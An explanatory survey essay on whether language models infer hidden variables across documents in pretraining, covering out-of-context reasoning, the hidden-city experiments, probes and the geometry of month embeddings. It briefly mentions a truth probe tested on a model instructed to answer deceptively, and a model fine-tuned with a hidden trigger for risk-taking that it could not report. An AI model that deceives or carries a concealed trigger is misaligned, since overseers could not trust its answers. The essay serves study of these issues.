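# Whether language models infer hidden structure across documents during ordinary pretraining

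## The question, and the fine-tuning experiments that raised it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. Developers set these weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes a vast general corpus, much of it from the web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of general-purpose AI, describes pretraining as using billions or trillions of examples and taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, a later and far smaller stage, developers train the pretrained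 model further on a dataset chosen for a particular purpose, such as a hospital's radiology reports.

A document is one self-contained item in a corpus, such as a web page, a book or a file of computer code. The content of many documents depends partly on a latent variable, which is something that none of them states. Suppose forty people review the same restaurant. They complain about slow service, a favourite dish missing from the menu and sauces that taste different from last year's, but nobody mentions that the chef has quit. The chef's departure is the latent variable behind their complaints.

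Someone who read all forty reviews together could guess what had happened. It is much less clear whether a language model draws such conclusions in ordinary pretraining, where the reviews are scattered among billions of unrelated pages and some of them are wrong. Researchers have shown that a model can do something similar when fine-tuned on data built for the purpose.

### Reasoning in the prompt and inference in the weights

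There are two ways to give a model the reviews. One is to paste all forty into the prompt, the text the model receives when it is used, and ask what has happened at the restaurant. The model can then compare the reviews and write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Its weights don't change. Anyone who doubts the answer can check it against the same forty reviews.

The other way is to train the model on the reviews. It processes each one separately, perhaps weeks apart, and each shifts the weights very slightly. Later, someone asks about the restaurant without including any reviews in the prompt. If the model answers correctly, it must have combined the hints either through the weight changes during training or in its internal computation while answering, and neither leaves written reasoning to inspect.

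Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a primer by one of the researchers who started this line of work, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, meaning the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. The definition covers both deduction, where a model joins two facts it learned separately, and induction from many observations. Evans's slides for a 2023 talk, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, use the example of inferring "B" from "A" and "A implies B". In ordinary reasoning the prompt contains both premises, whereas in out-of-context reasoning they appear only in separate training documents, and the model has to answer without a chain of thought.

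The restaurant example requires inductive out-of-context reasoning, which means inferring a latent variable from many training documents and using it later, with none of those documents in the prompt. Evans suggests that part of this reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data.

### The hidden-city experiment

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Connecting the Dots*. They did the work because a developer who deletes a dangerous fact from a training corpus may leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it.

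In their formal set-up, a task begins with a latent state $z$. One function, $\varphi_T$, generates training documents $d_1, \dots, d_n$ from $z$, and a second function, $\varphi_E$, generates test questions $Q$ from the same $z$. The researchers fine-tune the model on the documents alone, then test it on the questions with no training documents in the prompt. The questions must differ in form from the documents, and doing well on them must require having learned $z$. The questions also draw on skills and knowledge from pretraining, so the model has to connect these to what it learned in fine-tuning.

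In the hidden-city task, $z$ is the identity of five places (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) that appear in the data only under codenames such as "City 50337". Each document gives either the distance or the compass direction between a codenamed place and another city. One such statement barely narrows down the location. For example, a place 11,800 km from Santiago could lie anywhere on a large circle, and locating it takes distances from several cities.

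For each codenamed city, the researchers chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no close neighbour would reveal its location. They wrote each distance and each direction in five phrasings. Adding 45 comparisons among the codenamed cities gave 5,045 statements per city. They also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km and rounded it, so that a model could not match it to a figure memorised in pretraining.

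The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each with different codenames, for one pass over the data. When asked which city a codename stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. Other questions required a further inference. When asked which of five dishes was common in the hidden city, with the four wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, the models put 57% of their probability on the right dish, compared with 20% for random guessing. Because a model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unnamed city, the researchers also measured how often each correct name came up when they asked about codenames at random. The fine-tuned models consistently beat that baseline.

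The experiment's design helped the models a good deal. Every prompt, in training and in testing, began by stating that a GPS company had assigned an ID to each real city and that the assistant had access to the list, so the models did not have to infer that the IDs stood for cities. The choice of famous cities also mattered. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer with the more famous Istanbul, even if the data included distances to Turkish towns near Ankara.

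Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complicated latents, and left open how much it mattered in practice for the models of the time. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the same data, which hints that the ability improves with scale, though the models may differ in ways OpenAI has not published.

Treutlein and colleagues also placed up to 200 of the statements directly in GPT-3.5's prompt, without allowing a chain of thought, and found that it did no better than the baseline. This suggests that models infer a latent better from training than from prompting. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found the opposite with a newer model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using facts about invented people and nonsense categories. In one test, the training text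 always gave a fictional celebrity's name before the description, and the question gave the description and asked for the name. The model scored close to the maximum with the whole dataset in its prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning on it. The different tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. To identify a hidden city, a model must combine thousands of rough numbers that point to a place it already has a concept of, whereas the celebrity test depends on a single stated fact about an invented person. Success at one kind of out-of-context inference is therefore a poor predictor of success at another.

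The other study, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), examined what fine-tuning changes inside the model. The researchers repeated the hidden-city task on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, and found almost no inference when they fine-tuned every layer and only some when they fine-tuned a single middle layer. In this task and most of the others they tried, single-layer fine-tuning had the effect of adding a vector to the model's activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer), and this vector pointed in very nearly the same direction whatever the text.

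Wang and colleagues propose, as a loose hypothesis, that this vector steers the model towards a concept it already held. On this account, GPT-3.5 had learned in pretraining that there is a city in northern France with a certain cuisine and a certain distance from Santiago, and fine-tuning only had to attach a codename to it. If the hypothesis is right, the experiment shows a model recognising a hidden variable it could already represent. That may be a good deal easier than forming the representation in the first place, as a model in pretraining would often have to do.

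### Encoding, use and statement

"The model has inferred the latent" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The least demanding sense is encoding, which means that an observer can read the latent from the model's internal activations. Tree rings, for example, encode past rainfall. A botanist can find a drought in them, even though the tree doesn't use the record.

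Use is a stricter criterion that requires the model's behaviour to depend on the latent, so that a different value would have produced different outputs. Native English speakers use a word-order rule in this sense when they say "big red ball" and never "red big ball", though few of them could explain the rule.

Statement means that the model can say what the latent is, as a mechanic listens to an engine and names the worn bearing.

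The hidden-city models show that a model can use what it has inferred more reliably than it can state it. They gave compass directions with 100% accuracy and estimated distances to distant cities absent from the training data with an average error of 283 km, but they failed to name the hidden city almost half the time. The experiments did not examine the models' internal encoding of the city, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give outsiders access to a model's activations.

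Where researchers do have that view, they usually test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict the variable from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, warns that a probe can mislead in two ways. It may detect something merely correlated with the variable, as word frequency is with part of speech. Even when it detects the variable itself, later layers of the network may not use that information.

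Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in one case. They applied an existing probe for whether a statement is true to Google's Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively, and broke the model's activations down into thousands of component features. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how strongly each affected the model's True-or-False answer. The top 100 of the two rankings had 12 features in common, where chance would give fewer than one. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe had therefore picked up some features that affected the answer, but most of those it relied on had little effect.

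Xun's *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports a similar gap during pretraining, using Pythia, a family of open models published with snapshots from successive points in training. By step 1,000, the earliest snapshot in the study, a probe could pick out the target variable almost perfectly in models of every size. But shifting the activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect on the answers in 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot. This evidence is weaker because near-perfect scores so early in training suggest that the probe may have picked up something simple in the prompts, and because Xun tried only one basic way of shifting the activations.

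A model can also encode a fact but fail to state it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They measured knowledge of an answer by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and counting the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe on its activations. Measured knowledge was higher with the probe in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. These facts are very likely stated on some web page, so the experiment doesn't test inference from hints. But it does mean that a model's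 failure to state a latent is poor evidence that pretraining failed to pick it up.

### What a yes and a no would look like

Suppose the forty restaurant reviews are in a pretraining corpus and no document in it reports the chef's departure. If pretraining produces the inference, the finished model should do better than chance on questions unlike anything in the reviews, such as whether the person who ran the kitchen last year still works there. It should also do better than an otherwise identical model trained without the reviews. This advantage should grow with the number of reviews, and it should remain after a check confirms that no document gives the answer.

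If models don't infer hidden structure across documents during pretraining, that would be easy to miss. A model might write a convincing forty-first review that mentions the slow service, because it had learned what people say about this restaurant. Asked about the chef, it would answer with what is generally true of restaurants. And when a pretrained model did state a supposedly hidden fact, a search of the corpus would consistently find a page that stated it.

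The answer could also differ between the levels of encoding, use and statement. A probe might recover the chef's departure from a model's activations even if the model never mentions it and its answers do not depend on it.

It is hard to tell whether a model inferred a fact during ordinary pretraining or memorised it. In the hidden-city experiment, the researchers invented the codenames, so no earlier page could have revealed that City 50337 was Paris. A real pretraining corpus has no such safeguard, because a fact that seems to be only implied may be stated outright in a forum post or a foreign newspaper. On whether a model has reasoned or simply memorised its response, Evans says, "Often we do not know for sure." Researchers look for examples that seem very unlikely to have been memorised, but with a corpus of trillions of words, they have to judge what nobody has ever written down.

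## Does predicting the next word reward inferring a hidden variable?

Pretraining uses gradient descent to lower a single number, the loss. For each token, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of two. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. The loss has no term for hidden variables, so a model will infer one only if doing so lowers the loss, or as a side effect of how gradient descent lowers it.

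### The compression argument

Standard coding methods can use a model's probabilities to compress a text to a length almost exactly equal to the model's total loss on that text. Better prediction therefore means better compression, and using a hidden variable is often a very efficient way to compress.

Suppose a corpus gives the distance between every pair of 1,000 towns. A model could store all 499,500 distances separately, or it could store each town's latitude and longitude, 2,000 numbers in all, plus one rule for calculating the distance between two positions. The positions are latent variables, since no document needs to state them, and they would also help the model predict distances if some were missing from the corpus. This saving matters because a model has a fixed number of weights for trillions of tokens, and storing something once for use in many documents leaves room for other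 information.

This works well for latents that affect a great many predictions. It works much less well for a latent that matters only occasionally.

### How little a weak latent saves

Suppose a restaurant's chef is equally likely to have quit or stayed. If the chef has quit, 52.5% of reviews mention slow service; if not, 47.5% do. How many reviews would it take to establish whether the chef has quit, and how much would knowing this help a model predict the reviews?

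If the chef has in fact quit, each review shifts the log-odds towards the truth by an average of

$$0.525\ln\frac{0.525}{0.475} + 0.475\ln\frac{0.475}{0.525} = 0.05\ln\frac{0.525}{0.475} \approx 0.0050 \text{ nats.}$$

Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$ nats, so reaching them takes about $6.91/0.0050 \approx 1{,}380$ reviews on average. About 70 more of these reviews would mention slow service than not, but chance typically shifts that difference by 37, so the reviews would favor the wrong answer in about 3% of cases.

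A model that knows nothing about the chef predicts 50%. A model that knows the chef has quit predicts 52.5%, and on each review it saves

$$0.525\ln\frac{0.525}{0.5} + 0.475\ln\frac{0.475}{0.5} \approx 0.00125 \text{ nats} \approx 0.0018 \text{ bits.}$$

Over all 1,380 reviews, the saving is about 2.5 bits. Even an ideal learner would save less than that, because it starts out not knowing which case holds and incurs one bit of extra loss while finding out.

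Stronger hints barely change the saving. If the two rates were 75% and 25%, about 13 reviews would be enough to identify the latent, but knowing it in advance would again save only roughly 2.5 bits over those 13. Knowing a latent therefore helps a next-token predictor very little when the corpus holds just enough evidence to identify it. The saving becomes large only when the latent affects far more text than is needed to identify it. The same slight shift across a billion predictions would save 1.8 million bits, so latents that affect many words are the most likely to be worth learning.

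In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one of the models trained on a trillion tokens had a loss of about 2.2 bits per token on web text it had not seen. At that rate, 2.5 bits is about a trillionth of the total loss over the run. Each training step processed 8 million tokens. If 1,380 reviews were spread evenly through such a run, one would appear about every 86 steps, as a few words among 8 million tokens, and 47.5% of the reviews would push the weights in the wrong direction.

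The inference is still possible, because gradient descent doesn't discard small reductions in loss, and many small updates in a consistent direction can accumulate. But the updates have to change the same weights each time, and what the model learns in between must not undo them.

Competition for capacity can keep a model from learning even facts that the text states outright. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 30% of the mix or less, but about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. Longer training barely helped when the share was below the threshold at which recall jumps. At a 20% share, a model with 70 million weights saw each biography about 3,000 times and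 still recalled almost none of the facts. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, with the model's capacity going to whatever lowers the loss most.

Their models were tiny by current standards, and the threshold falls as models grow. The researchers also drew each person's birthplace, university and employer independently at random, which made the biographies as hard to compress as possible. Facts that share a latent would take less capacity to store, so they might be worth learning at frequencies too low for random facts. Scarce capacity therefore favours learning a latent that explains many facts and discourages learning one that explains only a few.

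### How fine-tuning data differ from web text

The hidden-city task is an extreme case of dense evidence. If knowing the city narrows a distance from an 18,000 km range to a 1,000 km range, it saves about four bits per statement, or about 10,000 bits over the 2,500 distances given for each city. All the statements also have the same subject and nearly the same form.

Another task in *Connecting the Dots* used weaker evidence. The researchers fine-tuned models on single flips of biased coins, then asked them about the bias. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often answered wrongly, but the probabilities they gave to the two options correctly identified the training coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. Models can evidently combine weak, noisy evidence when the training data contain little else.

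Each coin and each city also had a fixed name, so every example about it changed how the model handled the same few tokens. Reviewers on the web may call a restaurant by its name, its street or "that place by the station", and they have no name for the hidden variable they are unknowingly describing. Performance dropped in a task without names. Each document showed three inputs and their outputs for one of two unnamed arithmetic functions, and the models then had to pick the pair of functions from a list. They beat the baseline but did poorly in absolute terms.

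Fine-tuning also has few competing demands, since nearly every update trains the model on one narrow task. Researchers sometimes control the order of the data too, which is random in a shuffled web corpus. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots before examples of the chatbots' behaviour, because earlier work suggested that facts should come before their implications.

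These differences mostly make pretraining the harder setting, though *Connecting the Dots* points out that the diversity of pretraining data might help. A model trained on reviews, court records and job advertisements that all reflect the same hidden variable may be less likely to tie that variable to one format.

### Selecting a concept and building one

Perhaps the largest difference is that the fine-tuned models may already have had the concepts they needed. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning adds a "steering vector" towards such a concept, and they have evidence for this besides the hidden cities. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose the cautious option in a range of scenarios without labelling that option as cautious, and the model could then identify itself as cautious. The tokens that the added vector most resembled included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", along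 with similar words in Chinese, Kannada and Russian.

They also trained a single vector while keeping the model's weights fixed. This worked at least as well as fine-tuning on all but one task, where every method failed. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applied the method to models that can describe their own learned behaviour, and a single vector again recovered what fine-tuning had taught.

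Some of the results fit the hypothesis less well, though it remains plausible. The vectors learned in training for a city codenamed "City 12345" looked very little like the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the codename, and repeated runs produced different vectors. In the task that failed, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, but could not report that it had a trigger.

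If this is right, the fine-tuned models had little to learn, since picking one city out of 1,000 takes only ten bits of information. A small step towards the right city improves every prediction at once, so gradient descent has a clear direction. A model without the concept would have to form a new internal variable, make it respond to the right contexts and make its predictions depend on it. Any one of these changes alone would barely reduce its prediction error, whereas memorising a single association brings a small improvement straight away.

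Pretraining did build those city concepts, but atlases and encyclopaedias describe Paris in detail, so the concepts don't prove that a model can build one from hints. Late in pretraining, many latents would only need to be selected from concepts the model already has. A model trained on text about thousands of restaurants already has the concept of a chef quitting, and would only have to apply it to one more restaurant. A disease that nobody has yet described is much harder to infer, because the model would have to build the concept.

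### What models conclude about things they never saw together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, studied what a model learns about two variables that never appear in the same training text. Their theorem is about a chain $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to \dots \to Y_N$ in which each variable depends directly only on the one before it. Each training example gives the values of two neighbours in the chain. They ask how well the trained model estimates the probability of $Y_i$ given the value of a distant $Y_j$.

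They consider the model $q$ that minimises

$$R(q) = H(p,q) + H(u,q),$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy (the average loss), $p$ is the distribution of the training examples and $u$ gives every possible sequence equal probability. The term with $u$ pulls the model gently towards treating all outcomes as equally likely. For neighbours, the training data pull the other way, and the model ends up with a mixture of the true probabilities and the uniform ones. For distant variables there are no data to pull, so the model gives each of the $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible values a probability of $1/|\mathcal{X}|$, as if the two variables had nothing to do with each other.

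The same model can do better by working along the chain. It draws a value for the neighbour of $Y_j$, then for each variable in turn until it reaches $Y_i$, and averages over many such runs. The estimate is $\lambda p_d + (1-\lambda)/|\mathcal{X}|$, where $p_d$ is the true probability and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Its squared bias is $(1-\lambda)^2$ times that of the direct answer, so it is always smaller.

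Prystawski and colleagues then trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on more complex webs of 100 variables. Each example showed only a cluster of closely related variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models predicted one variable from another almost perfectly when they had seen the two together. For pairs they hadn't seen together, they were significantly more accurate when they first wrote out values for relevant intermediate variables. Writing out values for irrelevant variables didn't help.

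When direct answers failed, they tended towards the marginal, which is how common a value is overall. This tendency was strongest in models whose training clusters did not match the real influences. Their mean squared difference from the marginals was 0.02 to 0.03, compared with about 0.115 for models with matching clusters. The models with matching clusters were not simply reproducing overall frequencies, so they may have made part of the inference without written steps.

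The theorem does not account for the compression argument, because its $q$ can be any distribution, with no limit on capacity and no preference for simple solutions. It shows that training loss does not penalize ignorance of combinations that never occur in the corpus. If no review mentions the chef, a model that has inferred that the chef left and a model that has only learned the review statistics can have the same loss. The network then determines which of the two gradient descent produces.

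In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined such a case mathematically. Their training data include the city where each person lives, but the language of only some people. Everyone in Paris speaks French, though no example states that rule. They studied whether the model can infer the language of a Parisian whose language is missing from the data.

One experiment compared two versions of a one-layer transformer. In one, as in ordinary transformers, two separate matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ determine what the layer passes on. In the other, a single matrix $W_{OV}$ replaces their product. The two versions can represent exactly the same functions, and both reached zero training loss, but only the version with separate matrices predicted the unseen languages correctly.

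The reason lies in which solution gradient descent tends towards when many fit the data. Call the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of a wrong one the margin. Among weight settings whose margins on the training data are all at least 1, the single matrix tends towards the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With separate matrices, the product tends towards the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is low when a few repeated patterns account for the whole matrix. A small table of scores makes the difference visible:

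| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| speaks French | 1 | ? |

The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ with a 0 in the empty cell and 2 with a 1, so minimising it leaves the cell at zero. The nuclear norm is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ with a 0 but only 2 with a 1, because both rows then follow one pattern. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore puts a 1 in the cell, which fills in the French.

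For their full problem, Huang and colleagues prove that with separate matrices the margin on an unseen language is at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\; 1\right\},$$

where, for each city, $m_{\text{train}}$ people have a known language and $m_{\text{test}}$ do not. With the single matrix, the margin over the other languages is exactly zero. These two results hold the layer's attention weights fixed. A further theorem lets the single-matrix model learn its attention too, and shows that it still does no better than guessing evenly among the languages.

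This supports the view that transformers lean towards shared structure, because the rule linking cities to languages is itself a hidden variable. But the proof describes what a one-layer model converges to after very long training on evenly balanced data, whereas pretraining uses most documents only a few times. The guaranteed margin also shrinks as examples of the rule become rarer. If one person in 10,000 had a known language, the margin would be about 0.01.

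The same tendency also produces false conclusions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on facts about invented people, giving the second of two linked facts for only 20% of them. The models extended real links between cities and languages to the other people almost perfectly. They also extended made-up links, such as one between a person's country and preferred programming language, though less reliably. As few as four examples per link were enough. A model that learns hidden structure from the web this way would learn accidental patterns as well as causal ones.

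### What ordinary training leaves in the text

Pretraining on a text seems to miss some of what the text implies, since writing out those implications and adding them to the training data can improve a model. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out the background knowledge and reasoning behind passages from mathematical web pages. They then continued pretraining a model with 1.1 billion weights on the passages and these "latent thoughts" together. The model scored 25.4% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 5.7% after training repeatedly on the same pages without the thoughts and 11.2% after training on a far larger set of fresh pages.

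GPT-4o-mini knew far more mathematics than the model it was helping and could have supplied knowledge that the pages did not imply, so the gain may not show that ordinary training had left most of the inferable content behind. A control condition suggests that GPT-4o-mini's contribution mattered a great deal. When it paraphrased the same pages with reasoning steps included, the model trained on the paraphrases scored 19.4%, achieving about 70% of the full gain. Writing out solutions also improves scores on MATH, and the thoughts taught that habit directly. When Ruan and colleagues stopped their model from using its special format for thoughts during the test, its score fell to 20.3%, barely above the paraphrase result.

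Their self-training experiment is better evidence. They first trained a model on thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini. The model then wrote its own thoughts for a larger set of pages, sampling four for each passage and favouring those that best explained the text. They trained a new model on the result and repeated the process. MATH scores rose for three rounds and were higher than those of models trained on raw pages with the same amount of computation. The added content came largely from the model itself, so ordinary training had failed to extract something usable from the text. But each thought drew only on one passage and the few before it in the same document, so the experiment provides little evidence about hints scattered across documents.

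Yang and colleagues come closer to that question. They matched similar documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and trained a model to generate one from the other. They then used this model, without an outside teacher, to write new documents for a further pretraining run. In the smaller of their two main experiments, this produced 42% of the improvement in question-answering accuracy gained from 20 times as much real text. In the larger one, it produced 48% of the gain from extra real text.

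They explain the result with latent concepts. To predict document $d_2$ from a related document $d_1$, a model has to infer the concept $c$ that they share:

$$P(d_2 \mid d_1) = \int P(d_2 \mid c)\,P(c \mid d_1)\,dc.$$

They overstate the case in arguing that ordinary pretraining treats documents as independent and misses this signal. The ordinary loss is a sum of separate terms for each document, but the same weights have to predict all the documents, and the hidden-city models combined evidence across documents when trained with this kind of loss. Predicting the end of a document from its beginning also requires inferring what it is about. Part of the gain may also come from the extra variety of the synthetic documents, since the comparison model was trained on the same pages 20 times. The results are better evidence that ordinary training is inefficient at learning what documents have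 in common than that it cannot learn it.

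## Hidden variables recovered from word co-occurrence

When researchers plot a language model's activations for the names of the twelve months along the directions in which they differ most, the points form a ring in calendar order, with December next to January. The activations for years form a long curve. Weighted sums of the activations for a city's name give good estimates of the city's latitude and longitude.

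Time of year and position on the globe are latent variables that shape what many documents say, even when no date or map appears in them. They are the best-understood case of a model learning, from ordinary text training, something that separate documents have in common. Researchers know which statistics of the corpus cause the months to form a circle in the model's representations, and have deleted the most obvious of those statistics to test whether the circle remains.

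### Reading a map from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the names of 39,585 places to Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts a quantity by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. If $A$ holds the activations, with one row per place, and $Y$ holds the true coordinates, the weights $W$ are those that minimise

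$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2.$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from memorising the places it was fitted on. The probe can only take weighted sums, so it has little capacity to work out geography itself. A good score therefore suggests that the activations already arrange the places somewhat like a map.

The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. On places left out of the fitting, the largest Llama-2 model reached 0.91 for the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for New York City. A similar probe for the year historical figures died reached 0.84. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

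A probe can still supply some of the geography. If the activations record only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country lies, put every place at its country's centre and score well, although the model had no map. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give 0.5. This error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself had learned the layout.

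Since decoding does not establish use, they also looked for individual neurons that track place or date and intervened on them.

Llama-2 could have learned the locations from direct statements, since its training text very probably included atlases, gazetteers and tables of coordinates. These results therefore don't show where the map came from. To trace its source, researchers need a simpler model whose training statistics they can inspect and change.

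### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other. In 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, containing 2.72 billion words, they counted how often pairs of the 25,000 most common words appeared at most 16 positions apart, giving closer pairs more weight.

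Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a co-occurring pair consists of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the overall probability of word $i$. For unrelated words, $P_{ij}$ equals $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry is 0 if two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, 1 if they co-occur three times as often, and −2 if they never co-occur.

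A word embedding represents each word by a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Algorithms such as word2vec, which predate large language models, learn these vectors from co-occurrence alone. In effect, they fit the vectors so that their inner products match $M$ as closely as possible. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and is large when the vectors point the same way. The match can't be exact, because each word's vector has far fewer numbers than $M$ has columns.

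The best approximation keeps the leading eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector $v$ is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how much of the matrix the eigenvector accounts for. Each word's coordinate along a direction is its entry in that direction's eigenvector, multiplied by $\sqrt{|\lambda|}$.

For the months, these eigenvectors have a simple form because the co-occurrence statistics have a property that Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. How much the co-occurrence of two months differs from chance depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), which extends the theory to other symmetries, gives the example that January and February co-occur about as often as November and December. Each row of the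 12-by-12 block for the months is therefore the row above it shifted by one place. Let $C(k)$ be the entry for two months that are $k$ months apart, wrapping from December to January.

Now give each month an angle $\theta$, in steps of 30°, and try the pattern in which each month's number is $\cos\theta$. When the matrix multiplies this pattern, the month at angle $\theta$ receives a contribution from the months $k$ places before and after it. Together these contribute

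$$C(k)\left[\cos(\theta + 30°k) + \cos(\theta - 30°k)\right] = 2\,C(k)\cos(30°k)\cos\theta.$$

Whatever $k$ is, the result is $\cos\theta$ times a number that is the same for every month, so the cosine wave is an eigenvector. The same argument shows that the sine wave is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Using the cosine wave as the horizontal coordinate and the sine wave as the vertical puts each month at $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, a point on a circle 30° past the previous month.

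Waves that rise and fall two or more times a year are eigenvectors too. Which wave has the largest eigenvalue depends on how $C$ falls with the distance between months. Suppose $C$ is 1.0 for a month with itself and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for months one to six apart (these numbers are invented). The yearly wave then has an eigenvalue of 2.14, the twice-yearly wave 0.50 and the wave with three peaks 0.20. A pattern's width is proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue, so the yearly circle is about twice as wide as the next pattern, and a two-dimensional plot shows the circle. Adding a third dimension bends the circle into a saddle, a shape that earlier researchers had noticed in language models without knowing why it appeared.

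Years behave the same way, except that the sequence has two ends, so the waves trace an open curve. The curve from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, because the many articles about those years break the symmetry. For American states, the leading patterns vary slowly across the map, much as they do in a theoretical model where co-occurrence depends only on distance.

These slow waves also explain why linear probes work. Just as a few sine waves can approximate a straight line, a weighted sum of a few leading coordinates can approximate a date or a latitude. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at a predictable rate as the probe uses more coordinates, and they observe that rate in embeddings of the years from 1900 to 2020.

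### Deleting the evidence that links the months

Wikipedia contains many phrases like "January, February and March", so the circle could simply reflect text that lists the months in order. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set all 144 entries for pairs of months in the matrix to zero, as if the months were unrelated. They left the other 625 million entries unchanged and computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word.

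The months still formed a circle in the correct order. The inner products of their vectors also closely matched the original co-occurrences that the researchers had deleted. (They left "May" out when finding the main directions, because it is also a common verb.)

The order of the months came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often near "August". The vectors for "December" and "January" must each have a fairly large inner product with the vector for "ski", which pulls them closer together even when there is no co-occurrence count for the two months. One article might mention skiing in December and another skiing in January, and no article needs to mention both months.

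To isolate this effect, Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month-by-month entries set to zero, and still recovered the order of the months. With the hundred most seasonal words, the reconstruction was very accurate. When they used the words "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words, the order disappeared. The method therefore depends on words that carry information about the season, and doesn't arrange just any twelve words in a circle.

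The researchers chose the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors aligned with those of the months, so the smaller test shows that a few well-chosen words are enough, not that any ten words would be. The main test doesn't depend on this choice, but it leaves some fairly direct evidence in the matrix. The researchers deleted every count linking one month to another, but sentences about when the seasons fall, such as "Winter begins in December", still contribute counts.

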